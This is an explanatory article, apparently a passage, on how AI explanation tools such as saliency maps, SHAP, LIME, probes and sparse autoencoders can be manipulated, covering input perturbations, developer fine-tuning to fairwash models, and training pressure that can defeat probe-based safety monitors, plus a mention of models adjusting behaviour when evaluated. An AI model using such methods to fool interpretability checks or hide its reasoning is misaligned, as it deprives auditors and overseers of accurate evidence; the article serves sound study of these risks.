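# How explanations of AI models can be manipulated, and what that means for safety cases

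## What is an explanation of an AI model, and who could tamper with it?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of what the model relied on when it produced an output. People need such accounts because nobody writes down the rules that a modern model follows. Developers choose a training procedure, which sets millions or billions of internal numbers that even the developers cannot interpret directly. Researchers have built many tools that turn these numbers, or the model's behaviour, into something a person can inspect, such as a coloured overlay on an image or a list of labelled concepts. This field is called explainable AI or interpretability. Since 2017 researchers have also studied how someone can make these tools misrepresent what the model does.

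A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph, a passage of text or details about a loan applicant, and computes an output. A model that sorts inputs into classes outputs a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The model computes its output layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes slightly. If slightly brightening one pixel raises the score for "dog" at a rate of 0.02 per unit of brightness, that pixel's entry in the gradient is 0.02. The weights normally stay fixed after training, while the activations and gradient depend on the input.

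### What the main tools are supposed to show

An attribution map scores each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by how much it mattered to one prediction. For an image, this is a saliency map, with the influential regions in bright colours. The simplest version is the gradient, usually with the minus signs dropped. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, points out that the gradient measures sensitivity to very small changes and is not strictly a measure of relevance. Some later methods therefore multiply it by the input's values, and others average it over noisy copies of the input to reduce noise in the map. The map is meant to show which regions influenced the prediction, but it does not show how the model processed them, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

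Query-based explanations also give each part of the input a score, but they don't use the model's internals. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods, query the model on altered copies of the input and use its outputs to work out which parts made a difference. LIME sends about 2,000 such queries by default. These methods appeal to auditors because they can, in principle, be run on another company's service without access to the weights. The altered copies are often unlike any input the model receives in real use, for example photographs with grey patches where objects used to be. Such inputs are called off-distribution, and a model's behaviour on them is a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones.

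A feature visualisation is meant to show what one unit inside the model, typically a single neuron, responds to. Researchers either search a collection of images for those that activate the unit most strongly or synthesise an image that does so. If the results all contain dog snouts, the reader concludes that the unit detects dog snouts. This work helped found the current study of models' internal mechanisms. But many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues discuss at length, so one tidy picture may capture only part of what a neuron does.

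Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a way to deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a short list of active features. People, or other language models, then look at the inputs that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "French text" or "flattery". The list is supposed to show which concepts the model is using as it processes a passage. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat each label as a hypothesis that should predict what will and will not activate the feature in new text. They also warn that successfully steering a model with a feature doesn't show that its label is correct, because steering may work even when the label misdescribes the feature's role in the model's own computation.

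The last and simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a request is harmful. A good score shows that information about the property is present at that point in the network, but not that the model uses it. Probes began as a diagnostic technique for researchers, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes turning them into live safety monitors. They are attractive for this because a probe reuses activations the model has already computed, which takes much less compute than having a second language model read the full output.

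### Faithful, plausible, wrong and made wrong

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued for distinguishing two qualities that researchers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. The paper illustrates the difference with an imagined system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the right answers would come with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Users' approval of an explanation and their success at a task therefore cannot establish that the explanation is faithful.

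On this view, the worst kind of explanation is one that is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in outputs and hide how a model fails.

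Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it will misdescribe the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg thought it unproductive to keep refuting methods by counterexample, and asked for measures of how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Their point applies to all the research on manipulation, because showing that someone can fool a tool proves that the failure is possible but does not show how often it occurs or how much effort it takes.

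An explanation may also be wrong without anyone tampering with it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between attribution methods to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be "absent" and what the method compares the input with. For example, the scores may differ depending on whether an applicant's income is compared with zero or with the average income. Probes can also mislead. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites a finding that probes for malicious requests had relied on trigger words and phrasing, so that simple word counts did as well.

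An explanation has been manipulated, rather than being merely mistaken, when somebody or something has changed what it shows without a matching change in the model's computation. Suppose a lender's model relies on applicants' ethnicity and an attribution map shows this. If the lender retrains the model so that ethnicity no longer affects decisions, and the map then stops showing ethnicity as a factor, the new map reflects a real change in the model. If the lender changes only the map while the model still uses ethnicity, this is fairwashing, which means making an unfair model look fair through its explanations.

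Accidental errors in explanations tend to follow the data, so a large test on ordinary cases gives some idea of how common they are, but it may miss deliberate errors entirely. Noppel draws the same contrast for faults in the models themselves, where a shortcut learned by accident reflects regularities in the training data, while a hidden trigger planted by an attacker appears when the attacker chooses, perhaps only once.

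It is hard to tell whether a changed explanation has been forged or reflects a real change in the model's computation. Barez and colleagues point out that models with identical behaviour may carry out very different computations, so different explanations for two such models don't prove that the explanation method is at fault. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the research assumes the opposite, that two models making the same predictions must be using the same reasoning. An explanation that changes while the predictions stay the same is grounds for suspicion, but proving forgery also requires knowing, from some other source, what the model was computing before and after.

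### Who relies on explanations

A doctor may check a model's diagnosis against the saliency map on an x-ray. A person refused a loan wants to know which of their details counted against them, and in Europe both the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act call for explanations of automated decisions. Auditors and regulators use explanations to look for discrimination that a company has not admitted. In these settings, the reader usually cannot check the explanation against the model, and often receives it from the party that would benefit most from a reassuring one.

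AI developers are in a better position because they hold the weights, and they use the tools for their own purposes. In one well-known success, attribution maps showed that an image classifier was recognising horses by a photographer's watermark. The stakes are higher with language models. Behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one, and Barez and colleagues name confirming this absence as one of the jobs for which analysis of internal mechanisms is most needed. Such analysis could become part of the evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its readers may include the company's management, outside auditors and a regulator.

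### Three kinds of tampering

Surveys classify attacks on explanations by what changes and what has to stay the same. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) uses *f* for the model, *x* for the input, *f*(*x*) for the prediction and *g*(*f*, *x*) for the explanation. Tampering can start from the input *x*, the model *f* or the explanation method *g*. Noppel instead sorts attacks by point of access, which can be the input, the training data, the model or the whole system. For judging whom to trust, it is more useful to classify tampering by its source, which can be an outsider, the developer or the training process itself.

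An outsider can typically change only the input. The attacker replaces *x* with a near-copy *x*′ such that

*f*(*x*′) ≈ *f*(*x*), while *g*(*f*, *x*′) ≠ *g*(*f*, *x*).

The attacker must keep the prediction unchanged and the input looking the same. The literature usually expresses the second condition as a limit on the distance between *x* and *x*′. The attacker may know the model's weights or may have to work by trial and error, but does not alter the model. The victim is whoever reads the explanation for that one case. Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models*, give the example of a chest x-ray of a COVID-19 patient. An invisible alteration moves the highlighted area but leaves the correct diagnosis in place, and a physician who trusted the map could misjudge the disease. In their companion example, the map highlights watermarks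 on a lung cancer x-ray. Jyoti and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the watermarks. If so, the map accurately reflects a bad model, though on screen this case looks like the first.

Outsiders can also tamper with the model in one indirect way, by slipping doctored examples into its training data. Noppel considers this method largely unexplored for attacks on explanations.

The developer, or anyone else who controls the system, can change far more. For example, they can replace the model *f* with another model *f*′ that gives nearly the same predictions on real data but different explanations. Noppel distinguishes two meanings of "nearly the same". Under the looser one, *f*′ only has to be about as accurate as an honestly trained model, so it may make its mistakes on different people. Under the stricter one, *f*′ has to agree with *f* case by case, including on its errors.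 Meeting the looser standard is enough to pass an acceptance test, but the stricter one matters when *f*′ replaces a model already in use, because others could compare the two models' decisions.

Someone can also leave the model unchanged and tamper with the explanation pipeline, which is everything between the model and the text or picture that the reader receives. A company can choose the background data against which an explanation method computes its scores, or give customers explanations of a second, innocuous model instead of the one that made the decision. *When AI Persuades* (2026) considers a financial assistant where intermediary software rewrites the explanation on its way to the web page but cannot change the model's outputs. Either the developer or an intruder could do this. All these methods mislead auditors, regulators, customers and rejected applicants who depend on the system's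 owner for their view of it.

Attackers usually try to change the explanation while keeping the model's predictions the same, but some want the reverse. For example, an attacker may have planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the prediction whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. Because some defences flag inputs whose attribution map highlights a suspicious patch, this attacker wants the prediction to change but the explanation to look as harmless as before.

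Explanations can also become misleading without an attacker. Some developers train models on explanations, adding to the usual penalty for wrong answers a second penalty when the attribution map strays from regions that a person has marked as relevant. They hope the model will learn to use the object and ignore the background. Noppel warns that this closely resembles deliberate manipulation and may forge explanations by accident, because the penalty falls when the map improves, even if the model's reasoning does not. Choosing between finished models can have a similar effect. A company that trains ten models and releases the one with the cleanest probe readings may have picked the safest model, or the one on which the probe works worst. Favouring models that produce a particular reading on a tool, whether in training or in selection, puts optimisation pressure on that tool.

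Such a process can alter every weight in the model. It has to preserve only what else the developer rewards or selects for, usually good performance on the task, so the reading may not stay true. The error first misleads the developer, who has acted in good faith and has no culprit to look for, and then everyone who relies on the developer's evidence, including the readers of a safety case. A sufficiently capable model might add to the problem through its own behaviour. Barez and colleagues review evidence that some models recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour accordingly. That evidence concerns outputs, and does not show that a model would shape its own activations so that a probe or an SAE found nothing wrong.

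## How can a tiny change to an input alter the explanation but not the prediction?

An outsider who can edit only the input has less power than a developer or a training process, but that is often enough to change an explanation completely. A model with two inputs shows how. Suppose its output is simply the larger of the two:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = max(*x*₁, *x*₂).

At the point (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00. Raising the first input slightly would raise the output by the same amount, while raising the second slightly would not change it. The gradient is therefore (1, 0), and a map based on it attributes the output entirely to the first input. Lowering the first input by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.01 moves the point to (0.99, 1.00). The output is still exactly 1.00, but the gradient is now (0, 1), so the map attributes the output entirely to the second input.

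Many image classifiers contain huge numbers of similar switches called rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The example needs only one ReLU, because max(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₂ + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂). The graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at their edges. A small step across an edge therefore changes the output only slightly, but the gradient jumps from one fixed value to another. An attacker who wants a different map can look for nearby edges to cross while keeping the output unchanged.

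### Pushing the map away from the original

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) introduced attacks of this kind and called an explanation fragile if such an attack succeeds against it. They set a limit, ε, on how far any pixel could change. At each step, their algorithm computes how a slight change to every pixel would affect the map, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that alters the map most, and cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. After 300 steps, it returns the image with the most altered map among those that kept their label.

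This search is difficult on ReLU networks because the gradient is constant within each linear piece of the network's function. Slight changes to the pixels therefore don't change the gradient, so the algorithm has no direction to follow. For the search, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus, then checked the finished images on the original network.

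They tested 512 ImageNet photographs that the SqueezeNet network had classified correctly, then repeated the tests on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images. They attacked the plain gradient and two more elaborate methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients combines gradients from a series of images between a reference image and the real one. DeepLIFT traces differences from a reference image back through the network. They compared the maps from before and after each attack by the rank correlation between all the pixel scores and the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels.

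On both measures, the attacks changed the maps far more than random noise of the same size did. The labels stayed the same and the model's confidence barely changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, but it was still vulnerable. Random noise alone also had a large effect on one of the measures. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale left fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000, whichever method produced the map. A low overlap is therefore weak evidence that a map looks different to a person. The noise reshuffled the highest-scoring pixels but left the map's overall shape much as it was, whereas the most effective attack moved the whole highlighted area. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also measured how far the map's centre had shifted, which matched people's impressions best.

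A tiny change to an input can also alter the explanations from influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that contributed most to it. In a test using 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, changing each pixel's value by at most 8 left, on average, only two of the five most influential training images in the top five. In one case, the model became more confident in its correct prediction of a sunflower, but the training images given as the explanation changed to pink and red roses.

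### Drawing a map of the attacker's choice

Most of these attacks push the map away from the original without controlling where it ends up. Ghorbani and colleagues did steer some maps to a chosen region, for example from a truck to the cloud above it, but they gave no average results for this. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set out to reproduce an entire target map, pixel by pixel. With *t* for the target map and *g*(*x*) as shorthand for *g*(*f*, *x*), the altered image *x*′ has to meet three conditions:

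1. The output stays approximately the same: *f*(*x*′) ≈ *f*(*x*). This covers the probabilities of all the classes, not only the winning one.
2. The map is close to the target: *g*(*x*′) ≈ *t*.
3. The alteration *x*′ − *x* is too small for people to notice.

The attacker then adjusts the pixels step by step to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*g*(*x*′) − *t*‖² + γ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖².

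The first term is large when the map differs from the target, and the second is large when the output has changed. γ sets their relative weight. Neither term enforces the third condition, so Dombrowski and colleagues measured afterwards how closely the altered images resembled the originals.

Their main experiment used VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and six explanation methods. Three of these work from gradients (the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients). The others, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution, send scores backwards through the network under modified rules. They ran the attack 100 times for each method, each time picking two ImageNet photographs at random and altering one so that its explanation map matched the other's. A picture of a dog, for instance, ended up with the map of a cat. In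 another demonstration, the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

The altered images looked very similar to the originals, and their explanation maps closely resembled the target maps. No classification changed in any run, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues got comparable results on three other networks and succeeded on CIFAR-10 as well. They had full access to every network they attacked.

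This is a stronger result than producing a scrambled map, because a reader might dismiss a scrambled map as noise, while a chosen map can highlight something believable. The result is less surprising given the size of the input. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and holding a thousand class probabilities fixed places only a thousand restrictions on them, which leaves an enormous number of ways to alter the image.

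### Why the map can move so far

Counting shows that an attack is possible, but it doesn't explain why a tiny change should be enough. Dombrowski and colleagues explained this geometrically, using the plain gradient as their example.

The inputs that give the same output as the original image form a surface. If each input has only two values, *x*₁ and *x*₂, they form a curve instead, like a contour line on a map. For max(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 1, the curve has a vertical side and a horizontal side, which meet at a right angle at (1, 1). The point (1.00, 0.99) lies on the vertical side and (0.99, 1.00) on the horizontal one.

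The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. It points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, and since the output doesn't change along the surface, no part of the gradient points along it. An attacker who keeps the output constant must stay on the surface, so the direction of the gradient changes only if the surface bends. In a linear model, the surface is flat and every input has the same gradient. At the corner in the example, the perpendicular direction turns by 90 degrees.

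Curvature measures how quickly the perpendicular direction turns as one moves along the surface. A circle of radius *r* has curvature 1/*r*, so a small circle turns faster than a large one. A surface in many dimensions may bend by different amounts in different directions, and what counts here is the sharpest bend, λ. The map can change by at most the sharpest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled. For two points *p* and *q* on the surface, with *n* for the gradient scaled to length one, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

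‖*n*(*p*) − *n*(*q*)‖ ≤ |λ| *d*(*p*, *q*) ≤ β*C* *d*(*p*, *q*).

Here *d* is the length of the shortest path between the points along the surface. This may be much longer than the straight line between them, so two almost identical images can be far apart in the sense that matters for the bound. *C* is a constant that depends on the network's weights and on how small the gradient gets nearby. The number β belongs to softplus, the smooth replacement for ReLU:

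softplus(*z*) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(β*z*)).

The theorem requires this replacement because a ReLU's kink is infinitely sharp, which would make the bound infinite. Softplus has a gentle bend in place of the kink when β is small, and is almost identical to ReLU when β is large.

With softplus, the two-input example becomes *x*₂ + softplus(*x*₁ − *x*₂). The table compares the same two points for three values of β. "Change in direction" is the distance between the two gradients after each is scaled to length one.

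| β | Output at both points | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Sharpest curvature | Bound on change in direction | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.06 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 7.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1000 | 1.00 | (0.99995, 0.00005) | (0.00005, 0.99995) | 707 | 13 | 1.41 |

At β = 1, the surface bends so gently that the gradient hardly turns between the two points. At β = 10, the gradient turns ten times as far, and at β = 1000 it flips as it did originally. The bound grows in proportion to the curvature, which grows in proportion to β. By β = 1000, the bound no longer restricts anything, because two arrows of length one can't differ by more than 2. A high bound allows a large change but doesn't prove that there is one near a given image. The evidence that attackers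 can find such changes comes from the experiments.

A low β moves the smoothed function's output away from the original's, as the output column shows. At β = 1 the smoothed function gives 1.69 where the original gives 1.00, so its gradient is that of a noticeably different model. Dombrowski and colleagues still proposed smoothing as a defence, applied only when computing the explanation.

Even at β = 1, the top-ranked input changes from the first to the second, although neither score moves by more than 0.005. The theorem limits the distance between two maps, but people mostly look at which features rank highest. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, give an image example with two altered maps. The map at the smaller distance from the original shared only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the more distant one shared 92%. They conclude that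 reducing curvature is not enough to keep a ranking stable, since the ranking also depends on the gaps between the scores.

A tiny change can also have a larger effect when an image has more pixels. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in an image, with weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by about 3.9. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the sum by about 0.01. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 numbers, the coordinated shift adds about 0.55. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute part of the fragility to this effect, and they found CIFAR-10 images harder to attack than ImageNet ones.

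Ghorbani and colleagues also show why the attack needs a network of some complexity. If the output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient always has the same pattern and only its size varies. The alteration that changes this size most also changes the prediction most. In networks with more layers, the alteration that changes the gradient most can point in a different direction from the one that changes the prediction most. They found that the two directions can even be perpendicular, which lets an attacker change the map with little effect on the prediction.

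### Is the new map wrong?

In the two-input example, both gradients are correct. At (1.00, 0.99) the output responds only to the first input, and at (0.99, 1.00) only to the second. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise argue that saliency maps correctly measure the network's sensitivity at both images, and they attribute the fragility to the network rather than the method.

This defence justifies the method but not the way people usually read its maps. A doctor who looks at a map wants to know what in the x-ray led to the diagnosis, and expects the answer to hold for another x-ray that looks identical. A gradient only describes how the model's output responds to tiny changes around one exact set of pixel values. If that description changes completely between two images that nobody can tell apart, it answers the doctor's question poorly, even though it is accurate for both images.

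*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) treats curvature as the source of fragility in gradient maps, but shows that attention maps behave differently. Attention is how a transformer, the type of network behind language models and many recent image models, weights different parts of its input. The weights for each step add up to one, and how far an attacker can shift them depends on how sharply the network can concentrate them on a few parts. Training methods that reduced curvature made gradient maps more stable, but often did not help attention maps.

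Attacks also work on maps that use neither gradients nor attention weights. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Its maps score each patch of an image by how closely the model's representation of the patch matches that of a phrase. The attack changed no class probability by more than 0.004 on average, but it changed which patches scored highest. To measure this, they divided the number of highest-scoring patches that the old and new maps shared by the number that were in either. This overlap fell to between 0.45 and 0.55 on ImageNet, but only to between 0.73 and 0.87 on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs.

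### Chest x-rays

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2021) reported in *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Explainability in Medical AI* that small changes to chest x-rays could redirect saliency maps without changing the predictions. They expanded the work in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, using 191,229 frontal x-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. They trained two networks to detect five conditions, including an enlarged heart and atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung), and kept 202 of the x-rays for testing. They then altered the test images to make the map highlight an arbitrary square in the top right corner.

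The attack did not reduce the networks' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured this by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random x-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, and it was 0.88 both before and after. Across seven explanation methods and both networks, the new maps' similarity to the originals was between 0.32 and 0.54, and their similarity to the target was between 0.65 and 0.94, where 1 means identical. An unchanged AUC doesn't prove that every patient's prediction stayed the same, because it summarises the whole test set, but the attack was designed to preserve each prediction. In the example Zhang and colleagues show, the estimated probability of atelectasis stayed close to its original 58.1%.

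Two physicians then tried to pick out the altered x-ray in 270 pairs, after practising on 150 labelled ones. About half of the test pairs came from this attack and the rest from a related attack on the predictions. The more experienced physician, with 15 years in chest imaging, was right in 44.8% of pairs and the other in 23.3%. Neither could reliably identify the altered image, and Zhang and colleagues take the scores as confirmation that the alterations are hard to spot. But guessing would give about 50%, and a score as low as 23.3% is very unlikely to arise by chance. The second physician may have noticed a difference and systematically chosen the wrong image, or unanswered pairs may have counted as errors. The task would be harder in a hospital, where there would be no original for comparison.

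Some explanation methods resist tiny input changes much better than others. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, attacked ten methods on eight networks, changing each pixel by at most 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. On a standard vision transformer with chest x-rays of children, maps from AttnLRP kept a similarity of 0.92 to the originals, while maps from LibraGrad fell to 0.27. The attack ran for only 100 steps on 100 images per method, so AttnLRP may be less robust to a stronger attack.

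Repetto and colleagues also tested ordinary image defects. They used Grad-CAM, a widely used method that produces maps highlighting broad regions of an image. Lowering the contrast of skin photographs left one network's accuracy at 93%, but the similarity between its original and new maps fell to 0.60. On three other networks, the similarity was between 0.86 and 0.92. A doctor who sees an odd map therefore can't conclude that someone tampered with the image, since a change in scanner settings might have caused it.

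### Why not attack the prediction instead?

Someone who can alter a patient's x-ray could make the model miss the disease, which seems a more serious threat than a misplaced highlight. The same chest x-ray study shows that an attacker can do this while keeping the map similar to the original. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues altered images to reverse the predictions but preserve the maps. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.05 or less, while the maps kept a similarity of at least 0.76 to the originals. In one case the estimated probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%. They also tested images designed to fool their own networks on a company's prototype whose workings they couldn't see. Its AUC dropped by 8.6%, while its maps hardly changed.

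Altering only the explanation matters more when people act on the explanation map. Ghorbani and colleagues mention a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. If the model correctly reports a malignant tumour but the map points to healthy tissue, the biopsy may find no cancer. The correct label doesn't prevent this, and may even make the doctor more willing to trust the location.

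An attack that changes only the explanation is also more useful to an attacker when somebody checks the predictions but not the explanations. Hospitals can compare a model's diagnoses with laboratory results or a second doctor's opinion, and automatic monitoring usually tracks a model's outputs. Babadi and Karimipour point out that such monitoring is likely to miss an attack that moves only the highlight on an x-ray, and that a doctor who then doubts a correct diagnosis might delay treatment. An absurd highlight could also prompt a closer look that confirms the diagnosis, so a wrong but believable one is probably more dangerous. Hospitals also can't assume that testing a model against attacks on its predictions will cover attacks on its explanations, because Babadi and Karimipour found that attacks on predictions did not shift the highlights in the same way, even with much larger alterations.

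Either kind of attack requires access to the image before it reaches the model, which in a hospital usually means breaking into a computer system or having help from inside. Most of the attacks also need the model's gradients, which in practice means having its weights, but keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection. Images that Babadi and Karimipour designed to attack one version of CLIP also shifted the maps of another, though less. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* describes an attack that produces a chosen map without access to gradients or other internals. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies an image and keeps the versions that work best.

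In a third situation, an attacker leaves the predictions alone because they are already satisfied with them. A company that selects sample cases for an auditor wants the model to make the same decisions as it does in real use, because a discrepancy would raise questions, but it may want the explanations to show more acceptable reasons. It could alter each sample in the ways described here, but it would have to do so again for every new case, and the method would fail as soon as the auditor brought their own inputs. A company that controls the model can avoid both problems by changing the model instead.

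## How can a developer change a model so that its explanations hide what it uses?

The usual way to change a model's explanations is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a new objective. One part of the objective rewards correct predictions, and the other penalises explanations the developer doesn't want.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) introduced this kind of manipulation in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* with an imagined case of fairwashing. A developer finds that an income-prediction model relies on race and alters the model so that only its explanations change. A regulator can check the altered model's accuracy on fresh data, but has nothing to compare its explanations with unless the developer hands over the original model.

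### Image classifiers that highlight the wrong thing

Heo and colleagues fine-tuned three standard ImageNet classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, to distort the explanation maps produced by either Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In what they call passive fooling, the maps become uninformative. One version makes the map highlight the picture's frame whatever the picture shows. Another lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and a third moves the centre of the map as far as possible from its original position. In active fooling, the map highlights something specific and false. Using composite pictures that each contained an African elephant and a fire engine, they trained the models to swap the maps for the two classes, so that the explanation for "elephant" highlighted the fire engine.

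They tested passive fooling on 10,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set, which they had not used for fine-tuning. An image counted as fooled if its new map passed a threshold chosen for each attack. In 17 of the 18 combinations of network, explanation method and passive attack, more than half of the images counted as fooled. The best attacks fooled 99.9% of the images.

Active fooling was less reliable. On 200 new composites, the attack successfully swapped about 95% of VGG19's LRP maps. With Grad-CAM on the same network, it succeeded for 1% of the elephant maps and 70% of the fire engine maps, and on DenseNet121 it almost never worked. Hiding something is therefore easier for a developer than making the map support a particular false account.

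The fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. VGG19 originally classified 72.4% of the validation images correctly, and its manipulated versions classified between 70.4% and 72.1% correctly. ResNet50 fell from 76.1% to between 73.0% and 75.9%, and DenseNet121 from 74.4% to between 71.7% and 73.7%. The largest loss amounts to about 1,550 extra mistakes on the 50,000 images. A customer who never saw the original model would have no reason to find the lower accuracy suspicious.

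The new maps would not be deceptive if the fine-tuning had also changed which pixels the model relied on. Heo and colleagues checked this for one manipulated DenseNet121 by altering pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the model's score for its prediction fell. When they followed the original map, the score fell at almost the same rate in the original and manipulated models, so both apparently relied on much the same pixels. When they followed the new map, the score fell more slowly than when they altered pixels in random order, so the new map was a worse guide than chance to what the model used.

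Checking a second explanation method would often have exposed the manipulation. In the ResNet50 model trained to distort Grad-CAM, 97.3% of the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the frame, but only 0.8% of the LRP maps did. Attacks on LRP carried over better, and the corresponding LRP attack also distorted 42.1% of the Grad-CAM maps. But disagreement between two methods is weak evidence of tampering, because methods also often disagree about models that have not been manipulated. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

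Methods such as SmoothGrad, which combine gradients from many nearby inputs, are harder to fool than methods that use a single gradient. When Heo and colleagues visibly distorted SmoothGrad's maps, top-5 accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, whereas the other attacks lowered it by around 1 point. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's first five guesses.

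### Hiding a sensitive column

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, applied the approach to tables of personal data, where the reason for hiding something is more obvious. They trained small neural networks on four public datasets. Three cover income, credit and bank marketing, and the fourth, COMPAS, contains records about American defendants and their risk of reoffending. They then fine-tuned each network to hide one sensitive column, such as gender, race or age, by penalising the gradient of its error with respect to that column.

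The penalty acted only on a gradient, but the column also fell in the rankings of five other explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. On the income data, SHAP ranked gender among the five most important columns for about 3,800 people before the fine-tuning and for almost nobody afterwards. With LIME, the number fell from about 4,000 to 29. The effect also held for people whose records were not used in training.

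A model can use gender even when its gradient with respect to gender is zero for every applicant. Suppose the model codes gender as *s* = 0 or *s* = 1 and adds 3*s*² − 2*s*³ to the applicant's score. This adds 0 for one gender and 1 for the other, exactly as adding *s* would. But the slope of the curve is 6*s* − 6*s*², which is zero at both values. The curve rises only between 0 and 1, where there are no applicants, so a map based on the gradient at a real applicant gives gender an importance of zero.

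Flattening the curve in this way shouldn't fool a method that swaps one gender for the other and compares the outputs. The column also fell in SHAP's and LIME's rankings, so some of the networks may really have come to depend less on it. The changes in their predictions also suggest this. Average test accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, and the modified networks disagreed with the originals on 7% to 19% of test cases. These networks might meet the looser of Noppel's two standards, which requires similar accuracy, but not the stricter one, which requires agreement on each case.

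However, the modified networks were more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive column held constant, which suggests that they still made some use of it. Plots also showed that the average output of some networks still varied with the column. Dimanov and colleagues suggest that a network may also have switched to stand-ins, such as "husband" or "wife" in the marital-status column. Their results probably include both forged explanations and real changes in the models.

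The fine-tuning had no consistent effect on how differently the networks treated groups, for example in the share of deserving applicants they accepted from each group. Some networks became fairer and others less fair, although the explanations of all of them now made the sensitive column look unimportant.

A model can be unfair even if its score of zero for gender is accurate. Dimanov and colleagues give the example of a model whose output stays the same when only gender is changed. It judges all four men correctly but wrongly rejects the only woman. An auditor therefore has to check separately whether the model uses the gender column and whether its decisions disadvantage one gender.

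### A credit model with two sets of weights

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explained why such manipulation is possible in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, starting with a small model. A bank scores loan applicants on gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and on income, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, and a standard formula turns it into a probability of approval. The score's gradient is the list of weights, (0.9, 0.1), so anyone who looks at it can see the discrimination.

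The bank now adds a third column for tax paid. With a flat tax rate of 40%, every applicant's data satisfy

0.4 × income − tax = 0.

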